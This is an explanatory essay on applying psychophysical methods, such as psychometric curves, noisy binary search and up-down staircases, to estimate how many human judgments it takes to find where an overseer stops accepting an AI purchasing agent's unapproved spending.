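# How many human judgments does it take to locate an overseer's boundary of acceptable AI behavior?

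## What does it mean to measure a boundary of acceptable behavior?

An acceptability boundary is the line between what a person accepts from an AI system and what they refuse. For example, a company might let an AI agent buy supplies without asking for approval. Hardly anyone would object to a $5 purchase, but most people responsible for a budget would object to a $9,000 one, so their boundary lies somewhere in between. Psychophysics, the science of measuring how perception depends on a stimulus, has efficient methods for finding such points. Researchers developed them for faint lights and quiet sounds, but the calculations don't depend on the type of stimulus.

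In the purchasing example, the overseer is the person whose judgments decide what the agent may do. The overseer reads short descriptions of purchases the agent made on its own, one at a time, and judges each "acceptable" or "unacceptable". Only the amount spent changes from case to case, between $1 and $10,000. This amount is the severity, written x, and a log10 scale suits it, with $1 at 0, $100 at 2 and $10,000 at 4. Going from $10 to $20 is then as large a step as going from $1,000 to $2,000, which is probably closer to how people think about money than equal steps in dollars.

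### The curve behind the answers

A perfectly consistent overseer would accept every sum up to some limit and refuse every sum above it, and a graph of the answers would show a single step. Real answers are less tidy. Hexley, Morimoto and Spitschan (2023), in *Psychophysics*, trace the smooth S-shape of perceptual data to noise in the senses: the same faint light sometimes registers and sometimes does not. Hesitation plausibly does the same to an overseer, who may pass a $200 purchase before lunch and refuse it after. The psychometric function describes this by giving the probability of the answer "unacceptable" at each severity:

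P(unacceptable) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) F(x; α, β), where F(x; α, β) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − α)))

F is the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data by Identifying The Annotation Process* (Shajarisales, Spirtes and Zhang, 2020) took the formula from perception into machine learning to model which examples a human annotator selects for labeling. The formula's four parameters are still the standard way to describe yes/no answers to a graded stimulus, as in *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (2026).

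The parameter α is the location of the curve, the log-sum at which F reaches one half. β sets how steeply the curve rises there, which reflects how consistent the overseer is. With a high β, a small increase in the sum turns a near-certain "acceptable" into a near-certain "unacceptable". γ is the share of "unacceptable" answers that remains even at sums to which the overseer has no objection, such as $1. Psychophysicists call it the guess rate, because in a choice between two options a guesser is right half the time. With the purchasing agent, a wrong key press is a more likely cause than guessing. λ is the share of "acceptable" answers that remains at sums the overseer would certainly refuse. Shajarisales and colleagues mention a memory lapse or a sneeze as possible causes. The factor (1 − γ − λ) scales the logistic curve to fit between the floor and the ceiling that these rates set. Answers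 that ignore the case can distort the estimate, but for now both rates are zero.

Now set α = log10(200), about 2.30, and β = 5 per log10 unit. The curve gives these probabilities:

| Sum spent without asking | Probability of "unacceptable" |
|---|---|
| $20 | 0.7% |
| $52 | 5% |
| $100 | 18% |
| $200 | 50% |
| $400 | 82% |
| $1,000 | 97% |

A threshold is the severity at which the curve reaches a stated probability. *Learning to Observe* (2019), on how well people detect changes to images, defines it for any probability the experimenter picks. Hexley and colleagues call the usual 50% an arbitrary convention. For a logistic curve with γ = λ = 0, the threshold for probability p is x = α + ln(p / (1 − p)) / β. At p = 0.5 the logarithm is zero, so the threshold is α, or $200. At p = 0.05 the logarithm is −2.94, dividing by β = 5 gives −0.59, and the threshold falls to 10^1.71, about $52.

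A cautious company may prefer a $52 limit to a $200 one. With a $200 limit, the agent can make $200 purchases, about half of which the overseer would refuse. If the agent's purchases are spread evenly on a log scale from $1 to its limit, the overseer would refuse about 6% of them under a $200 limit and about 0.6% under a $52 limit. The lower limit causes more interruptions, because the agent has to ask about every purchase between $52 and $200, and the overseer would approve nearly four in five of those. It is probably still worth the interruptions when the company cannot get its money back.

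The cautious limit also depends on the overseer's consistency, β, so two overseers with the same 50% threshold can need very different limits. If α is $200, the 5% threshold is about $102 when β is 10 and about $7 when β is 2.

### A threshold without right answers

Threshold measurement goes back to Gustav Theodor Fechner, who formalized psychophysics in 1860. In experiments that descend from his work, the experimenter usually knows the right answer on every trial. For example, if the experimenter left a light off and the observer reports seeing it, the observer is mistaken. Counting these mistakes shows how readily the observer says yes. This matters because two people with equally sharp eyes will give different yes/no thresholds if one of them wants to be surer before saying yes.

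Hexley and colleagues call this response bias. They advise either separating it from sensitivity in the analysis or avoiding it with a forced-choice task, in which participants pick which of two intervals contains the stimulus. *Psychophysical Evaluation of Human Performance in Detecting Digital Face Image Manipulations* (2022) gives the same warning about yes/no tasks.

In the purchasing agent's case, a developer wants to know the bias, meaning how much the overseer will tolerate before answering "unacceptable." No hidden fact about an ordinary $150 purchase makes either answer correct, so the threshold describes the overseer, and nobody can score it for accuracy. An experimenter can still check whether the overseer gives the same answers next week and whether the fitted curve predicts the answers to new cases.

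Forced choice doesn't locate the boundary either. Asked whether a $100 or a $500 purchase is worse, nearly every overseer will pick the $500 one, wherever their boundary lies. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models on people's choices between outputs, has the same limitation when it relies on comparisons alone, because they rank the outputs without showing where a person would start refusing them.

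Some researchers would say that such questions can have right answers. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell note that a person may answer a question about values badly for reasons such as bias, missing knowledge and limited time. They hold that a right answer can still exist, which is the answer the person would give without those limits. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute, likewise assumes for its problems that someone could in theory know the quality of an AI system's outputs.

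On that view, a snap judgment about $150 could be wrong, but experimenters don't have the ideal answer to compare it with. They could instead measure the threshold twice, once with quick answers and once after deliberation, and report both results.

Some oversight tasks have right answers, such as finding defects in code. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people overseeing AI agents. They tested the code and looked over its results but did not run the particular check that could have revealed a hidden fault. Their confidence stayed flat from task to task, while their success at finding defects varied considerably. Whether a defect exists is a matter of fact, so misses can be counted. If the description of a purchase conceals that the price is three times the market rate, the overseer's answer will reflect both a missed fact and a judgment of acceptability. Cases meant to locate a boundary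 should therefore state the facts relevant to it.

### What the curve takes for granted

The formula rests on five assumptions, and an ordinary purchasing agent could break any of them.

A single graded dimension, x, has to capture every relevant difference between cases. A $150 order of printer paper and a $150 gift card for a stranger have the same x, though few overseers would treat them alike. Many behaviors that matter, such as reading private files, have no natural unit. The curve also has to keep rising as x increases, but an overseer who suspects fraud in a $3 charge for an industrial pump may refuse it and then accept $300 for the same pump.

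Each answer has to be independent of the earlier ones, which fails if the overseer feels that the budget is spent after five approvals in a row. The boundary also has to stay fixed from the first question until the measurement is used, but a month of sensible purchases might well raise it.

The answers also have to come from one person, or from a group that agrees. Suppose one manager's threshold is $50 and another's is $800, both with β = 5, and an analyst pools equal numbers of their answers. The pooled curve crosses 50% at $200. The stricter manager refuses that amount about 95% of the time and the more lenient one about 5%, so the pooled "boundary" falls at an amount that neither manager has much doubt about.

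### Why developers need the boundary

Humans cannot approve every action an agent takes in a long and complex chain, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), so the agent needs a threshold for when to ask. The paper recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, with looser requirements for agents that have proved reliable. Someone still has to decide where those points are. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) suggests that human involvement is often most valuable at decision boundaries and anomalies, but states that its examples do not establish the correct threshold. *Progressive Autonomy as Preference Learning* (Ou, 2026) reports that the literature on graduated autonomy mostly leaves this threshold as a tier that someone sets by hand.

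Surveys show that people consider some uses of AI acceptable and others unacceptable. In *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025), 587 Americans judged 100 AI applications, and their collective judgments ranged from highly unacceptable to fully acceptable. In *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026), 200 people rated socially intelligent agents on a scale from 0 to 1. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (Besanson and Todeschini, 2026) treats the accuracy people require of AI as a tolerance that depends on the stakes and the burden of correcting an error.

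*Diverse Perspectives on AI* (Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues, 2025) has the questions closest to an overseer's judgment. It asked 197 people whether particular AI uses should be developed, yes or no, and how confident they were. With yes coded as 1 and no as −1, the answers about an AI lawyer averaged 0.04, so about 52% said yes. Confidence in judgments of professional uses averaged around 4 on a five-point scale, so the even split apparently came from people who were fairly sure of opposite answers, like the two managers.

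Mun and colleagues also asked what would change each person's mind. One respondent would accept an AI that interviews applicants for government programs if it only read and screened applications and left the decisions to others. This respondent was describing a boundary on a scale of autonomy. But surveys of this kind compare one use with another. To find where a person's answer changes, an experimenter has to vary the severity of a single use in steps.

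### How close anyone has come

Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem* that human judgments enter every stage of the training that aligns AI systems with people's wishes, and they call the cognitive and social properties of those judgments "strikingly under-examined". In *who understands alignment anyway*, Jessica Hullman (2024) suggested that psychophysics could help with collecting human feedback. When a commenter doubted its relevance, she named some problems the two share: how many items to show people, how that affects noise, and how to model the stupid errors people make.

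Nobody appears to have run the experiment on overseers. It would use an adaptive method, which chooses each case based on the answers so far. A staircase raises or lowers the severity of the next case by fixed rules. QUEST keeps a probability distribution over the threshold and tests near its best estimate. The psi method picks the case expected to most reduce uncertainty about the threshold and slope. Eight searches on December 6, 2026, six of the preprint server arXiv and two of the open web, found no published study that used any of these three methods to measure what AI behavior overseers find acceptable. The searches did not cover PubMed, which indexes biomedical literature, so they could have missed a study there.

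Some existing work is closely related. *Psychophysics of user acceptance of social cyber-physical systems* (2024) reviews psychophysical explanations of users' acceptance of robots and similar machines. *Perceptual Requirements for Low-Latency Head-Mounted Displays* (2026) fits a psychometric function for each of 30 headset users, but measures acceptability separately, with ratings on a five-level scale.

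In the closest experiment with people, *CALM* (Gao, Zhu and Zhuang, 2026) measured how near a humanoid robot could come to a seated person before the person wanted it to stop. The robot approached each of 41 participants from 3.5 meters away at 0.4 meters per second, and the participant clicked a mouse to stop it at the edge of comfort. Each participant did this once for every combination of four arm postures and two room sizes. Participants stopped the robot 31 to 36 centimeters farther away when its arms were fully outstretched.

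Gao and colleagues then computed the distance at which they expected only 20% of people to intervene, which ranged from 0.88 to 1.47 meters across conditions. This is a cautious threshold like the $52, except that the 20% is a share of people, while the percentage in the purchasing example is a share of one person's repeated answers. With a single approach per condition, we cannot tell how consistent any individual is. The steady approach also resembles the method of limits in psychophysics, which Hexley and colleagues rate as less accurate than other methods because people get used to the stimuli or anticipate the change.

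The closest work in subject is Ou's model of which actions a supervisor will let an agent take. The supervisor approves or denies each proposed action. The model gives every action a hidden acceptability score and uses an S-shaped curve to convert that score into a probability of approval. It also shares evidence between similar actions, so denying one destructive database command lowers the predicted approval of another. Software then allows actions with high predicted approval, blocks those with low predicted approval, and asks the supervisor about the rest. In a simulation of 1,500 decisions, the software decided 68% of actions without asking during the validation phase, with 97.3% accuracy. Over the scored phases, it asked the supervisor 508 questions, compared with 940 under a policy of always asking.

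The supervisors were synthetic, and their answers came from the same kind of curve that the model assumes. So the simulation shows that the method can recover a boundary of the expected form, but not whether people have one. Choosing the cases where the model was most uncertain also didn't reduce the number of judgments needed. With the same number of questions, it located the boundary with 76.5% accuracy, against 78.4% for choosing cases at random. The gap is small and noisy, but Ou also found it with a stationary supervisor, and attributes it to a selection rule that never returns to regions where the model is already confident.

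## What is the smallest number of judgments that could be enough?

Suppose the purchasing agent's overseer always accepts sums up to $200 and always refuses larger ones. An experimenter who doesn't know the limit can find it by binary search, repeatedly asking about the middle of the remaining range and dropping the half that the answer rules out. The range initially spans four log10 units, from $1 to $10,000.

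| Question | Sum | Answer | Range left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | acceptable | $100 to $10,000 |
| 2 | $1,000 | unacceptable | $100 to $1,000 |
| 3 | $316 | unacceptable | $100 to $316 |
| 4 | $178 | acceptable | $178 to $316 |
| 5 | $237 | unacceptable | $178 to $237 |

After five answers, the range is 4/2⁵ = 0.125 units wide. If the company had accepted a cell 0.16 units wide, whose top is about 1.45 times its bottom, it would still have needed five questions, because the scale holds 25 such cells and four yes/no answers have only 16 possible combinations. In general, the number of questions is log2(range/precision), rounded up. Here log2(4/0.16) is 4.64, which rounds up to five. No other choice of questions has a better worst case, so *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) calls the method information-theoretically optimal.

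For this overseer, greater precision takes few extra questions. Ten questions would narrow the range to about 1%, and extending the scale to $100 million would add only one question to the original five.

### When some answers point the wrong way

An overseer can refuse a sum below their threshold or accept one above it, and binary search cannot recover from such an answer. If the threshold is above $100 but the overseer refuses $100 at the first question, every later question concerns a smaller sum, and the search ends just under $100. If each answer has a one-in-five chance of being inconsistent with the threshold, five answers in a row are all consistent with it only about a third of the time.

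The remedy is to make the rejected half less probable without discarding it. The idea comes from communications engineering. As *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) recounts, Horstein analyzed a sender who transmits a number over a noisy channel and can see which bits the receiver got. The sender keeps reporting whether the number lies above or below the median of what the receiver currently believes. Frazier, Henderson and Waeber (2016), in *Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation*, set out the same idea as the probabilistic bisection algorithm. It requires a known probability c, above one half, that an answer points the right way:

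1. Start with a probability distribution over the position of the threshold, for example a flat one from $1 to $10,000 on the log scale.
2. Ask about the median of the distribution.
3. Multiply the probability on the side the answer points to by 2c, and on the other side by 2(1 − c). Each side held half the probability before the answer, so the total is still 1.
4. Return to step 2. When the questions run out, the median is the estimate.

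With c = 0.8, the first question is again about $100. If the overseer accepts it, the probability that the threshold lies above $100 rises from 50% to 80%. The next question is about the new median, $562, which is lower than the $1,000 binary search would use. If the overseer refuses $562, the one after is about $191. The probability that the threshold is below $100 is still 32%, so later answers can move the search back below $100 if the first answer was a mistake.

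The estimate closes in on the threshold at a geometric rate, according to *Probabilistic Bisection Algorithm Provably Achieves Exponential Convergence*, which is also how binary search behaves with error-free answers. Burnashev and Zigangirov had worked out the cost in 1974 for a version that divides the scale into equal cells and, as *Optimal query complexity for private sequential learning against eavesdropping* (2019) describes it, asks only about the edges between them. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, give their result. To find the right cell among n with a probability δ of failure, the expected number of questions is at most

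[log2 n + log2(1/δ) + log2(c/(1 − c))] / C, where C = 1 + c log2 c + (1 − c) log2(1 − c)

C is the information in one answer, measured in bits. An answer that is always correct carries one bit, and one that is correct 80% of the time carries 0.28. For 25 cells and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about 39 questions at 80% accuracy, compared with five for the unwavering overseer. The number of questions still grows logarithmically with the number of cells, so making the cells ten times narrower adds only about 12 questions.

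### Why a real boundary is harder to find

A fixed error rate is not realistic for an overseer, because most of the inconsistent answers come from sums close to the threshold. With the threshold at $200 and β = 5, as in the running example, the errors look like this:

| Sum | Answers that point the wrong way | Judgments of this sum needed to tell which side of the threshold it is on |
|---|---|---|
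| $400 | 18% | 6 |
| $250 | 38% | 64 |
| $225 | 44% | about 230 |
| $210 | 47% | about 1,400 |

The last column gives the number of judgments at which a 95% interval around the refusal rate would typically just exclude 50%. Near the threshold, the refusal probability differs from 50% by about β/4 times the distance to the threshold in log10 units. The random error in an observed rate shrinks only with the square root of the number of judgments, so halving the distance takes about four times as many judgments.

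Karp and Kleinberg posed the problem in this form in 2007. They imagined a row of n coins, arranged so that the probability of heads increases along the row. The probabilities are unknown, and the task is to find a place where they pass within ε of a target. Coins near the target may be nearly impossible to tell apart, as neighboring sums are for an overseer. Karp and Kleinberg proved that the number of flips must grow as log(n)/ε². Gretta and Price compare the task to finding the dose of a substance that kills half a population, where errors also become far more frequent near the answer.

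Gretta and Price also give a lower limit that can be calculated for the purchasing agent. Suppose a procedure searches 25 candidate sums for the place where the refusal rate passes between 40% and 60%. To succeed 95% of the time, it needs at least 115 judgments on average in the hardest case. If the band is 45% to 55%, it needs more than 460. The hardest case for the 40% to 60% band is an unusual overseer who refuses 40% of all purchases below the boundary, however small, and 60% of all purchases above it. People with clearer views about extreme sums are easier to measure, but an experimenter who assumes only that the refusal rate rises with the sum can't rule this case out.

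A procedure with a slightly worse growth rate can also be the better choice in practice. Karp and Kleinberg's algorithms have the best possible growth rate, and a binary search that repeats each question several times has a slightly worse one. But Gretta and Price estimate that the better of Karp and Kleinberg's two algorithms overtakes this simple repetition only when the number of coins exceeds a 1 followed by 100 billion zeros.

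Frazier and colleagues also adapt probabilistic bisection by repeating each question, but the number of repeats depends on the answers. The experimenter adds 1 to a running total for each answer that points up the scale and subtracts 1 for each that points down. Once the total after m answers is at least √(2m(ln(m + 1) − ln γ)) away from zero, the experimenter treats its sign as a single answer and updates the distribution. This combined answer points the wrong way with a probability of at most γ/2. With γ = 0.1, even an overseer who always gives the same answer has to answer ten times, and the number of answers needed grows without limit as the question gets closer to the threshold. The error still shrinks exponentially with the number of combined answers, but with the number of individual judgments it shrinks slightly more slowly than one over the square root.

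Another difficulty with people is that someone who has just refused a $191 purchase will probably refuse it again to be consistent, so the repeats would add very little information. An experimenter could vary the sums slightly or space the repeats out among other cases.

The number of judgments needed grows as the inverse square of the error only for some ways the curve can cross 50%. *Algorithmic Connections Between Active Learning and Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Ramdas and Singh, 2015) describes the crossing with an exponent k, where the probability's distance from one half grows as the distance from the threshold to the power k − 1. After T judgments, the smallest achievable error is roughly proportional to T^(−1/(2k − 2)). The logistic curve crosses in a nearly straight line, so k = 2 and the error falls as 1/√T. With k = 3, the curve flattens out as it crosses, and halving the error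 takes 16 times as many judgments. An overseer with no real opinion about anything between $100 and $400 would be closer to this case, though the exact position of the 50% point probably doesn't matter much for them.

### How much one judgment can reveal

For the logistic curve, the minimum follows from a short calculation. Let p be the probability of "unacceptable" at the sum in question, and let y be 1 if the overseer answers "unacceptable" and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of the answer is

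y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

Its derivative with respect to α, the location of the threshold, is −β(y − p). This averages zero over many answers, and its variance is β²p(1 − p), because y has variance p(1 − p). Statisticians call this variance the Fisher information. It adds up over independent judgments, and by the Cramér–Rao bound no unbiased estimate can have a variance below one over the total. The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. So n judgments placed exactly at the threshold carry information nβ²/4, and

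standard error of α ≥ 2/(β√n)

*Adaptive Psychophysical Procedures* (Treutwein, 1995), a review of methods from perception research, uses a more general version of this formula as the standard for an ideal procedure. For a target probability p, the variance is p(1 − p) divided by the product of n and the square of the curve's gradient at the target. At the 50% point of the logistic curve, the gradient is β/4 and the two formulas agree.

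In the running example β is 5. With 25 judgments the standard error is at least 0.08 log10 units, and a 95% interval reaches 1.96 times as far in each direction, which is a factor of about 1.4. The company would know that the threshold lies between about $139 and $287. With 100 judgments the factor is 1.2, and the interval runs from $167 to $240. The overseer's consistency matters as much as the number of questions:

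| Judgments | β = 2 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.09 |
| 400 | 1.25 | 1.09 | 1.05 |

Each entry is the factor by which the 95% interval extends above and below the estimate. Doubling β has the same effect as quadrupling the number of judgments, so describing the cases more clearly may help more than adding cases, if it makes the overseer more consistent. For a 95% interval 0.16 units wide, the overseer with β = 5 has to give at least 96 judgments, while the perfectly consistent overseer can reach that width in five.

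All these figures assume that the experimenter knows the slope and places every judgment at the threshold. The second condition is circular, because the judgments are meant to find the threshold. Khuri, Mukherjee and colleagues (2006), in *Design Issues for Generalized Linear Models*, call this the design dependence problem. One solution they review is to start from a guess and update it as the answers come in.

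A case that misses the boundary by a little is still informative. Judging a $400 purchase gives 59% as much information about α as judging a $200 one, but judging a $1,000 purchase gives only 11%. If the experimenter spreads the cases evenly on the log scale from $1 to $10,000, the average judgment gives a fifth of the maximum information, so matching 25 ideal judgments takes about 125. Avoiding these extra judgments is the main reason to use an adaptive method.

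Over many trials, an adaptive method can become almost as precise as one that starts with the ideal question. *Nonlinear sequential designs for logistic item response theory models* (2009) analyzes computerized exams that match each question's difficulty to the current estimate of the student's ability. With β set to 1, the variance of the estimate approaches 4/n, the same as if every question had been at the ideal difficulty. This requires questions at every difficulty, which are easier to supply with sums of money than with exam questions. Over realistic numbers of trials, the gap can be large. *On the theoretical error bound for estimating psychometric functions* (Dai and Richards, 2011) reports threshold variances in perception experiments that were 7 times the bound for simulated observers and 18 times for human ones, so 25 and 100 are best read as minimums.

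Judgments at the threshold reveal nothing about the slope, because any overseer refuses half the purchases at their own threshold, whether β is 2 or 10. Karmali, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2015), in *Determining thresholds using adaptive procedures and psychometric fits*, worked out the best placements for a curve based on the normal distribution, which looks much like the logistic. Information about the location peaks at the 50% point. Information about the spread, which determines the slope, is zero there and peaks where about 94% of answers are the same. An experimenter who wants to estimate both has to ask about some sums on either side of the threshold and accept a less precise estimate of it.

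### The price of a cautious limit

A company that can't recover its money may want the 5% threshold, which is $52 in the example. Each judgment made at $52 provides β² × 0.0475 of information, compared with β² × 0.25 at the 50% threshold of $200. The ratio is 5.3, so matching the precision of 25 judgments at $200 takes about 132 at $52, and matching 100 takes about 526. For a 1% threshold, the ratio is 25.

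Treutwein also notes that targets further from 50% need more trials. The curve is flatter there, so a small error in the measured refusal rate becomes a large error in dollars. Answers at $52 are less variable than answers at $200, because nearly all of them are "acceptable", but this only partly offsets the flatness. The gradient falls by the same factor as the variability, and the formula squares the gradient. With few judgments, even the formula is too optimistic. An overseer who refuses 5% of $52 purchases will accept 25 in a row about 28% of the time, and the experimenter then learns only that the 5% threshold probably isn't far below $52.

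An experimenter who trusts the shape of the curve needs fewer judgments. If β is known to be 5, the 5% threshold lies a fixed distance below the 50% threshold on the log scale, so the same 25 judgments at $200 locate both equally precisely. They put the 5% threshold between about $36 and $74.

This depends heavily on β, and *Fitting the psychometric function* warns that researchers often have no justification for the slope they assume. If β is really 2, the overseer would refuse 24% of the $52 purchases that the company believes are safe. More judgments at $200 would narrow the interval around the wrong limit without ever exposing the mistake.

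Estimating β from the same overseer removes most of the saving. The best design for an unknown slope can be calculated from the information matrix that Khuri and colleagues give for the logistic curve. It puts about nine in ten judgments near $66 and the rest near $604. It needs 4.9 times as many judgments as locating the 50% threshold, only slightly fewer than the 5.3 times needed when asking at $52 directly. The shortcut saves the most judgments when the slope comes from another source, such as earlier sessions with the same person. A slope from other overseers would help only if people are similarly consistent, which nobody has measured for judgments of AI behavior.

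Even a correct slope at $200 leaves the tail uncertain. A curve based on the normal distribution, with the same threshold and the same slope at $200, stays within about one percentage point of the logistic curve between $100 and $400. But its 5% threshold is $60 instead of $52, and its 1% threshold is $36 instead of $24. The two curves are hard to distinguish using judgments from the middle of the scale. Distinguishing them would take many judgments of small purchases, which the shortcut was meant to avoid.

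## How does a staircase find the boundary?

A staircase raises the sum after each "acceptable" judgment and lowers it after each "unacceptable" one, which brings the cases close to the threshold. A person could follow this rule by hand. Such rules date from the 1940s. Two older procedures also locate thresholds, but they waste more judgments.

### The older procedures

In the method of limits, the experimenter moves severity in one direction until the answer changes. For the purchasing agent, an ascending series might start at $10 and double the sum until the overseer refuses. The estimate is the midpoint of the last two sums. In *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics*, a classic paper on hearing tests, Levitt (1971) objects that most of these judgments fall far from the threshold and that the estimate depends on the starting level and the step size.

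This dependence follows from the overseer's inconsistency. Each sum in an ascending series gives the overseer another chance to refuse too early, and the first refusal ends the series. For the overseer in the running example, with a threshold of $200 and β = 5, the ascending estimates average about $157. Estimates from a series that starts at $5,120 and halves the sum each time average about $255. Smaller steps add chances to stop early, so multiplying by 1.41 instead of 2 lowers the ascending average to about $124. *Psychophysical Evaluation of Human Performance in Detecting Digital Face Image Manipulations* recommends alternating the two directions and averaging the results. The errors cancel in this example because the logistic curve is symmetric.

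In the method of constant stimuli, the experimenter chooses a fixed set of severities, often five to nine, and presents each one many times in random order. The overseer can't anticipate the next one, and the answers cover enough of the range to check the shape of the curve. Levitt's rule of thumb is to cover the range from 10% to 90%, which is $73 to $550 for this overseer. Seven sums spaced evenly over that range on the log scale give, on average, two-thirds as much information about the threshold as judgments made at $200. But choosing the range often takes a preliminary experiment. Without one, an experimenter who spreads the seven sums evenly from $1 to $10,000 gets only about a sixth as much information as from judgments at $200.

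### The simple staircase

A simple staircase can begin like an ascending series, but it continues after the first refusal, lowering the sum after each refusal and raising it after each acceptance. Because refusals are more common than acceptances above the threshold and less common below it, the sum tends to move back toward the threshold and stays near the 50% point. Each change of direction is called a reversal, and Levitt recommends continuing until there have been at least six or eight.

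He also advises starting at the best available guess. If that guess may be poor, the first steps should be large, because small steps can use up most of the judgments before the staircase reaches the threshold. When the steps shrink during the run, Levitt puts the loss of efficiency at 25% if the first step is twice the ideal size and close to 100% if it is half the ideal size.

*A sequential design for extreme quantiles estimation under binary sampling* (2020), which concerns tests of how much stress an item survives, recommends a step between half and twice the standard deviation of the distribution behind the curve. In the running example, each step would multiply or divide the sum by between 1.5 and 5.3. The right step depends on the overseer's consistency, which the experimenter may not know either. To work around this early in a run, Levitt suggests asking how confident the overseer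 is and taking a larger step after a confident answer.

An overseer may notice that every approval leads to a larger purchase and adjust their answers. Experimenters often run two staircases at once and switch between them at random to make the next case harder to predict. *Perceptually-Guided Adjusted Teleporting* (2026) did this to measure how people perceive changes to the distance they teleport in virtual reality. One staircase started high and the other low, and each ran until it had five reversals. The researchers chose staircases because the method of constant stimuli would have needed many trials and still given only a coarse threshold.

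### Twenty judgments on the purchasing agent

Suppose the experimenter starts at $10, changes the sum by a factor of four until the second reversal and by a factor of two after that, and stops at the twelfth reversal. The answers below are simulated from the running example's curve, using the decimal digits of π as random numbers. The simulated overseer refuses a purchase if the next two digits, read as a percentage, are below the curve's refusal probability for that sum.

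| Judgment | Sum | Answer | Move | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | acceptable | × 4 | |
| 2 | $40 | acceptable | × 4 | |
| 3 | $160 | acceptable | × 4 | |
| 4 | $640 | unacceptable | ÷ 4 | 1 |
| 5 | $160 | unacceptable | ÷ 4 | |
| 6 | $40 | acceptable | × 2 | 2 |
| 7 | $80 | acceptable | × 2 | |
| 8 | $160 | unacceptable | ÷ 2 | 3 |
| 9 | $80 | acceptable | × 2 | 4 |
| 10 | $160 | acceptable | × 2 | |
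| 11 | $320 | unacceptable | ÷ 2 | 5 |
| 12 | $160 | acceptable | × 2 | 6 |
| 13 | $320 | unacceptable | ÷ 2 | 7 |
| 14 | $160 | unacceptable | ÷ 2 | |
| 15 | $80 | acceptable | × 2 | 8 |
| 16 | $160 | acceptable | × 2 | |
| 17 | $320 | unacceptable | ÷ 2 | 9 |
| 18 | $160 | acceptable | × 2 | 10 |
| 19 | $320 | unacceptable | ÷ 2 | 11 |
| 20 | $160 | acceptable | stop | 12 |

The experimenter drops the first two reversals because they occur while the staircase is still searching for the right region. The average of the other ten on the log scale is $184, a little below the true threshold of $200. Using an even number of reversals gives equal numbers of peaks and valleys. Levitt reports that in sampling studies this average was nearly as precise as a maximum-likelihood fit in long runs, and more efficient in runs of fewer than 30 trials, as long as the curve was reasonably symmetric.

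A different averaging or stopping rule would have given a slightly different estimate. Kaernbach (2009), in *Re: Usual settings for the transformed up-down procedure*, a post to a mailing list for hearing researchers, recommends averaging all levels from the point where the step size stops changing, including the level that would have come next. That gives $175. Stopping at the eighth reversal, after 15 judgments, would have given $160.

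These differences are small compared with the uncertainty, since the 95% interval runs from about $112 to $301 even if the experimenter knows the slope. The 20 judgments carry as much information about the threshold as 13.4 judgments made exactly at $200, or two-thirds of the maximum. The seven well-placed constant stimuli gave the same information per judgment, but this experimenter started at $10 without knowing the range. Levitt similarly estimates that a well-designed staircase comes within about 30% of the precision of ideal placement.

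### Rules that settle away from 50%

Levitt's transformed rules change how many answers it takes to move. Suppose the experimenter lowers the sum only after two refusals in a row, and raises it after any acceptance. If p is the probability of a refusal at the current sum, the next move is downward with probability p × p and upward otherwise. The staircase settles where the two moves are equally likely:

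p² = 0.5, so p = 0.707

If the staircase lowers the sum only after three refusals in a row, it settles where p³ = 0.5, so p = 0.794. For the overseer in the example, staircases using the two rules settle at about $300 and $372. Perception researchers need these rules for forced-choice tasks with two options, where guessing alone gives 50% correct.

A company that wants a cautious limit needs the reverse rule, in which the experimenter raises the sum only after two or three acceptances in a row and lowers it after any refusal. Requiring two acceptances leads to a sum of $133, where the acceptance rate is 70.7% and the refusal rate is 29.3%. Requiring three leads to $107, where the rates are 79.4% and 20.6%.

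Levitt's rules are still in use. *Effect of an auditory static distractor on the perception of an auditory moving target* (2025) ran four interleaved staircases aimed at 70.7%, halved the steps after the third and fifth reversals, and stopped each staircase at 12 reversals or 60 trials. The researchers had to discard three staircases from one participant, whose repeated errors at low speeds pushed the next speed below zero. This can't happen with sums of money on a log scale, because every value on the scale is positive.

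Kaernbach (1991), in *Simple adaptive testing with the weighted up-down method*, proposed moving after every answer but making the steps up and down different sizes. The sum has no tendency to rise or fall when

step up × P(acceptable) = step down × P(unacceptable)

For a refusal rate of 25%, the step down must be three times the step up. The experimenter can target any refusal rate this way, while the simplest transformed rules can target only a few. Kaernbach also argues that transformed rules ignore some of the answers. If raising the sum takes three acceptances in a row, an overseer who accepts twice and then refuses causes the same step down as one who refuses immediately. In his simulations, with 10,000 runs per condition, the weighted rule took about 10% fewer trials than the two-in-a-row rule to reach a given precision.

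Oron (2007), in *Up-and-Down and the Percentile-Finding Problem*, favored the in-a-row rules, which converged faster and gave more precise estimates than the other up-and-down designs he compared for the same targets. Kaernbach's advantage was small, and his two rules aimed at slightly different percentages, so the choice between them probably matters less than the step size.

### The cost of a 5% target

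To settle at a 5% refusal rate, a transformed rule has to raise the sum only after n acceptances in a row, where 0.95ⁿ = 0.5. This gives n = 13.5, and rounding up to 14 puts the target at 4.8%. *Additional rules for the transformed up-down method in psychophysics* (Brown, 1996) measures how many answers a rule needs per move, on average. The average is 1 for the simple staircase, 1.7 for two in a row and 2.4 for three. The same calculation gives about 10.4 for 14 in a row, so 20 moves near the target take about 207 judgments.

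Each of these moves gives more information than a move of the simple staircase, because the chance of 14 acceptances in a row changes faster with the sum than the chance of a single acceptance does. Locating the cautious target takes about 5.7 times as many judgments as locating the 50% point with equal precision. This is close to the 5.3 calculated earlier for ideal placement, so the in-a-row rule itself wastes few judgments.

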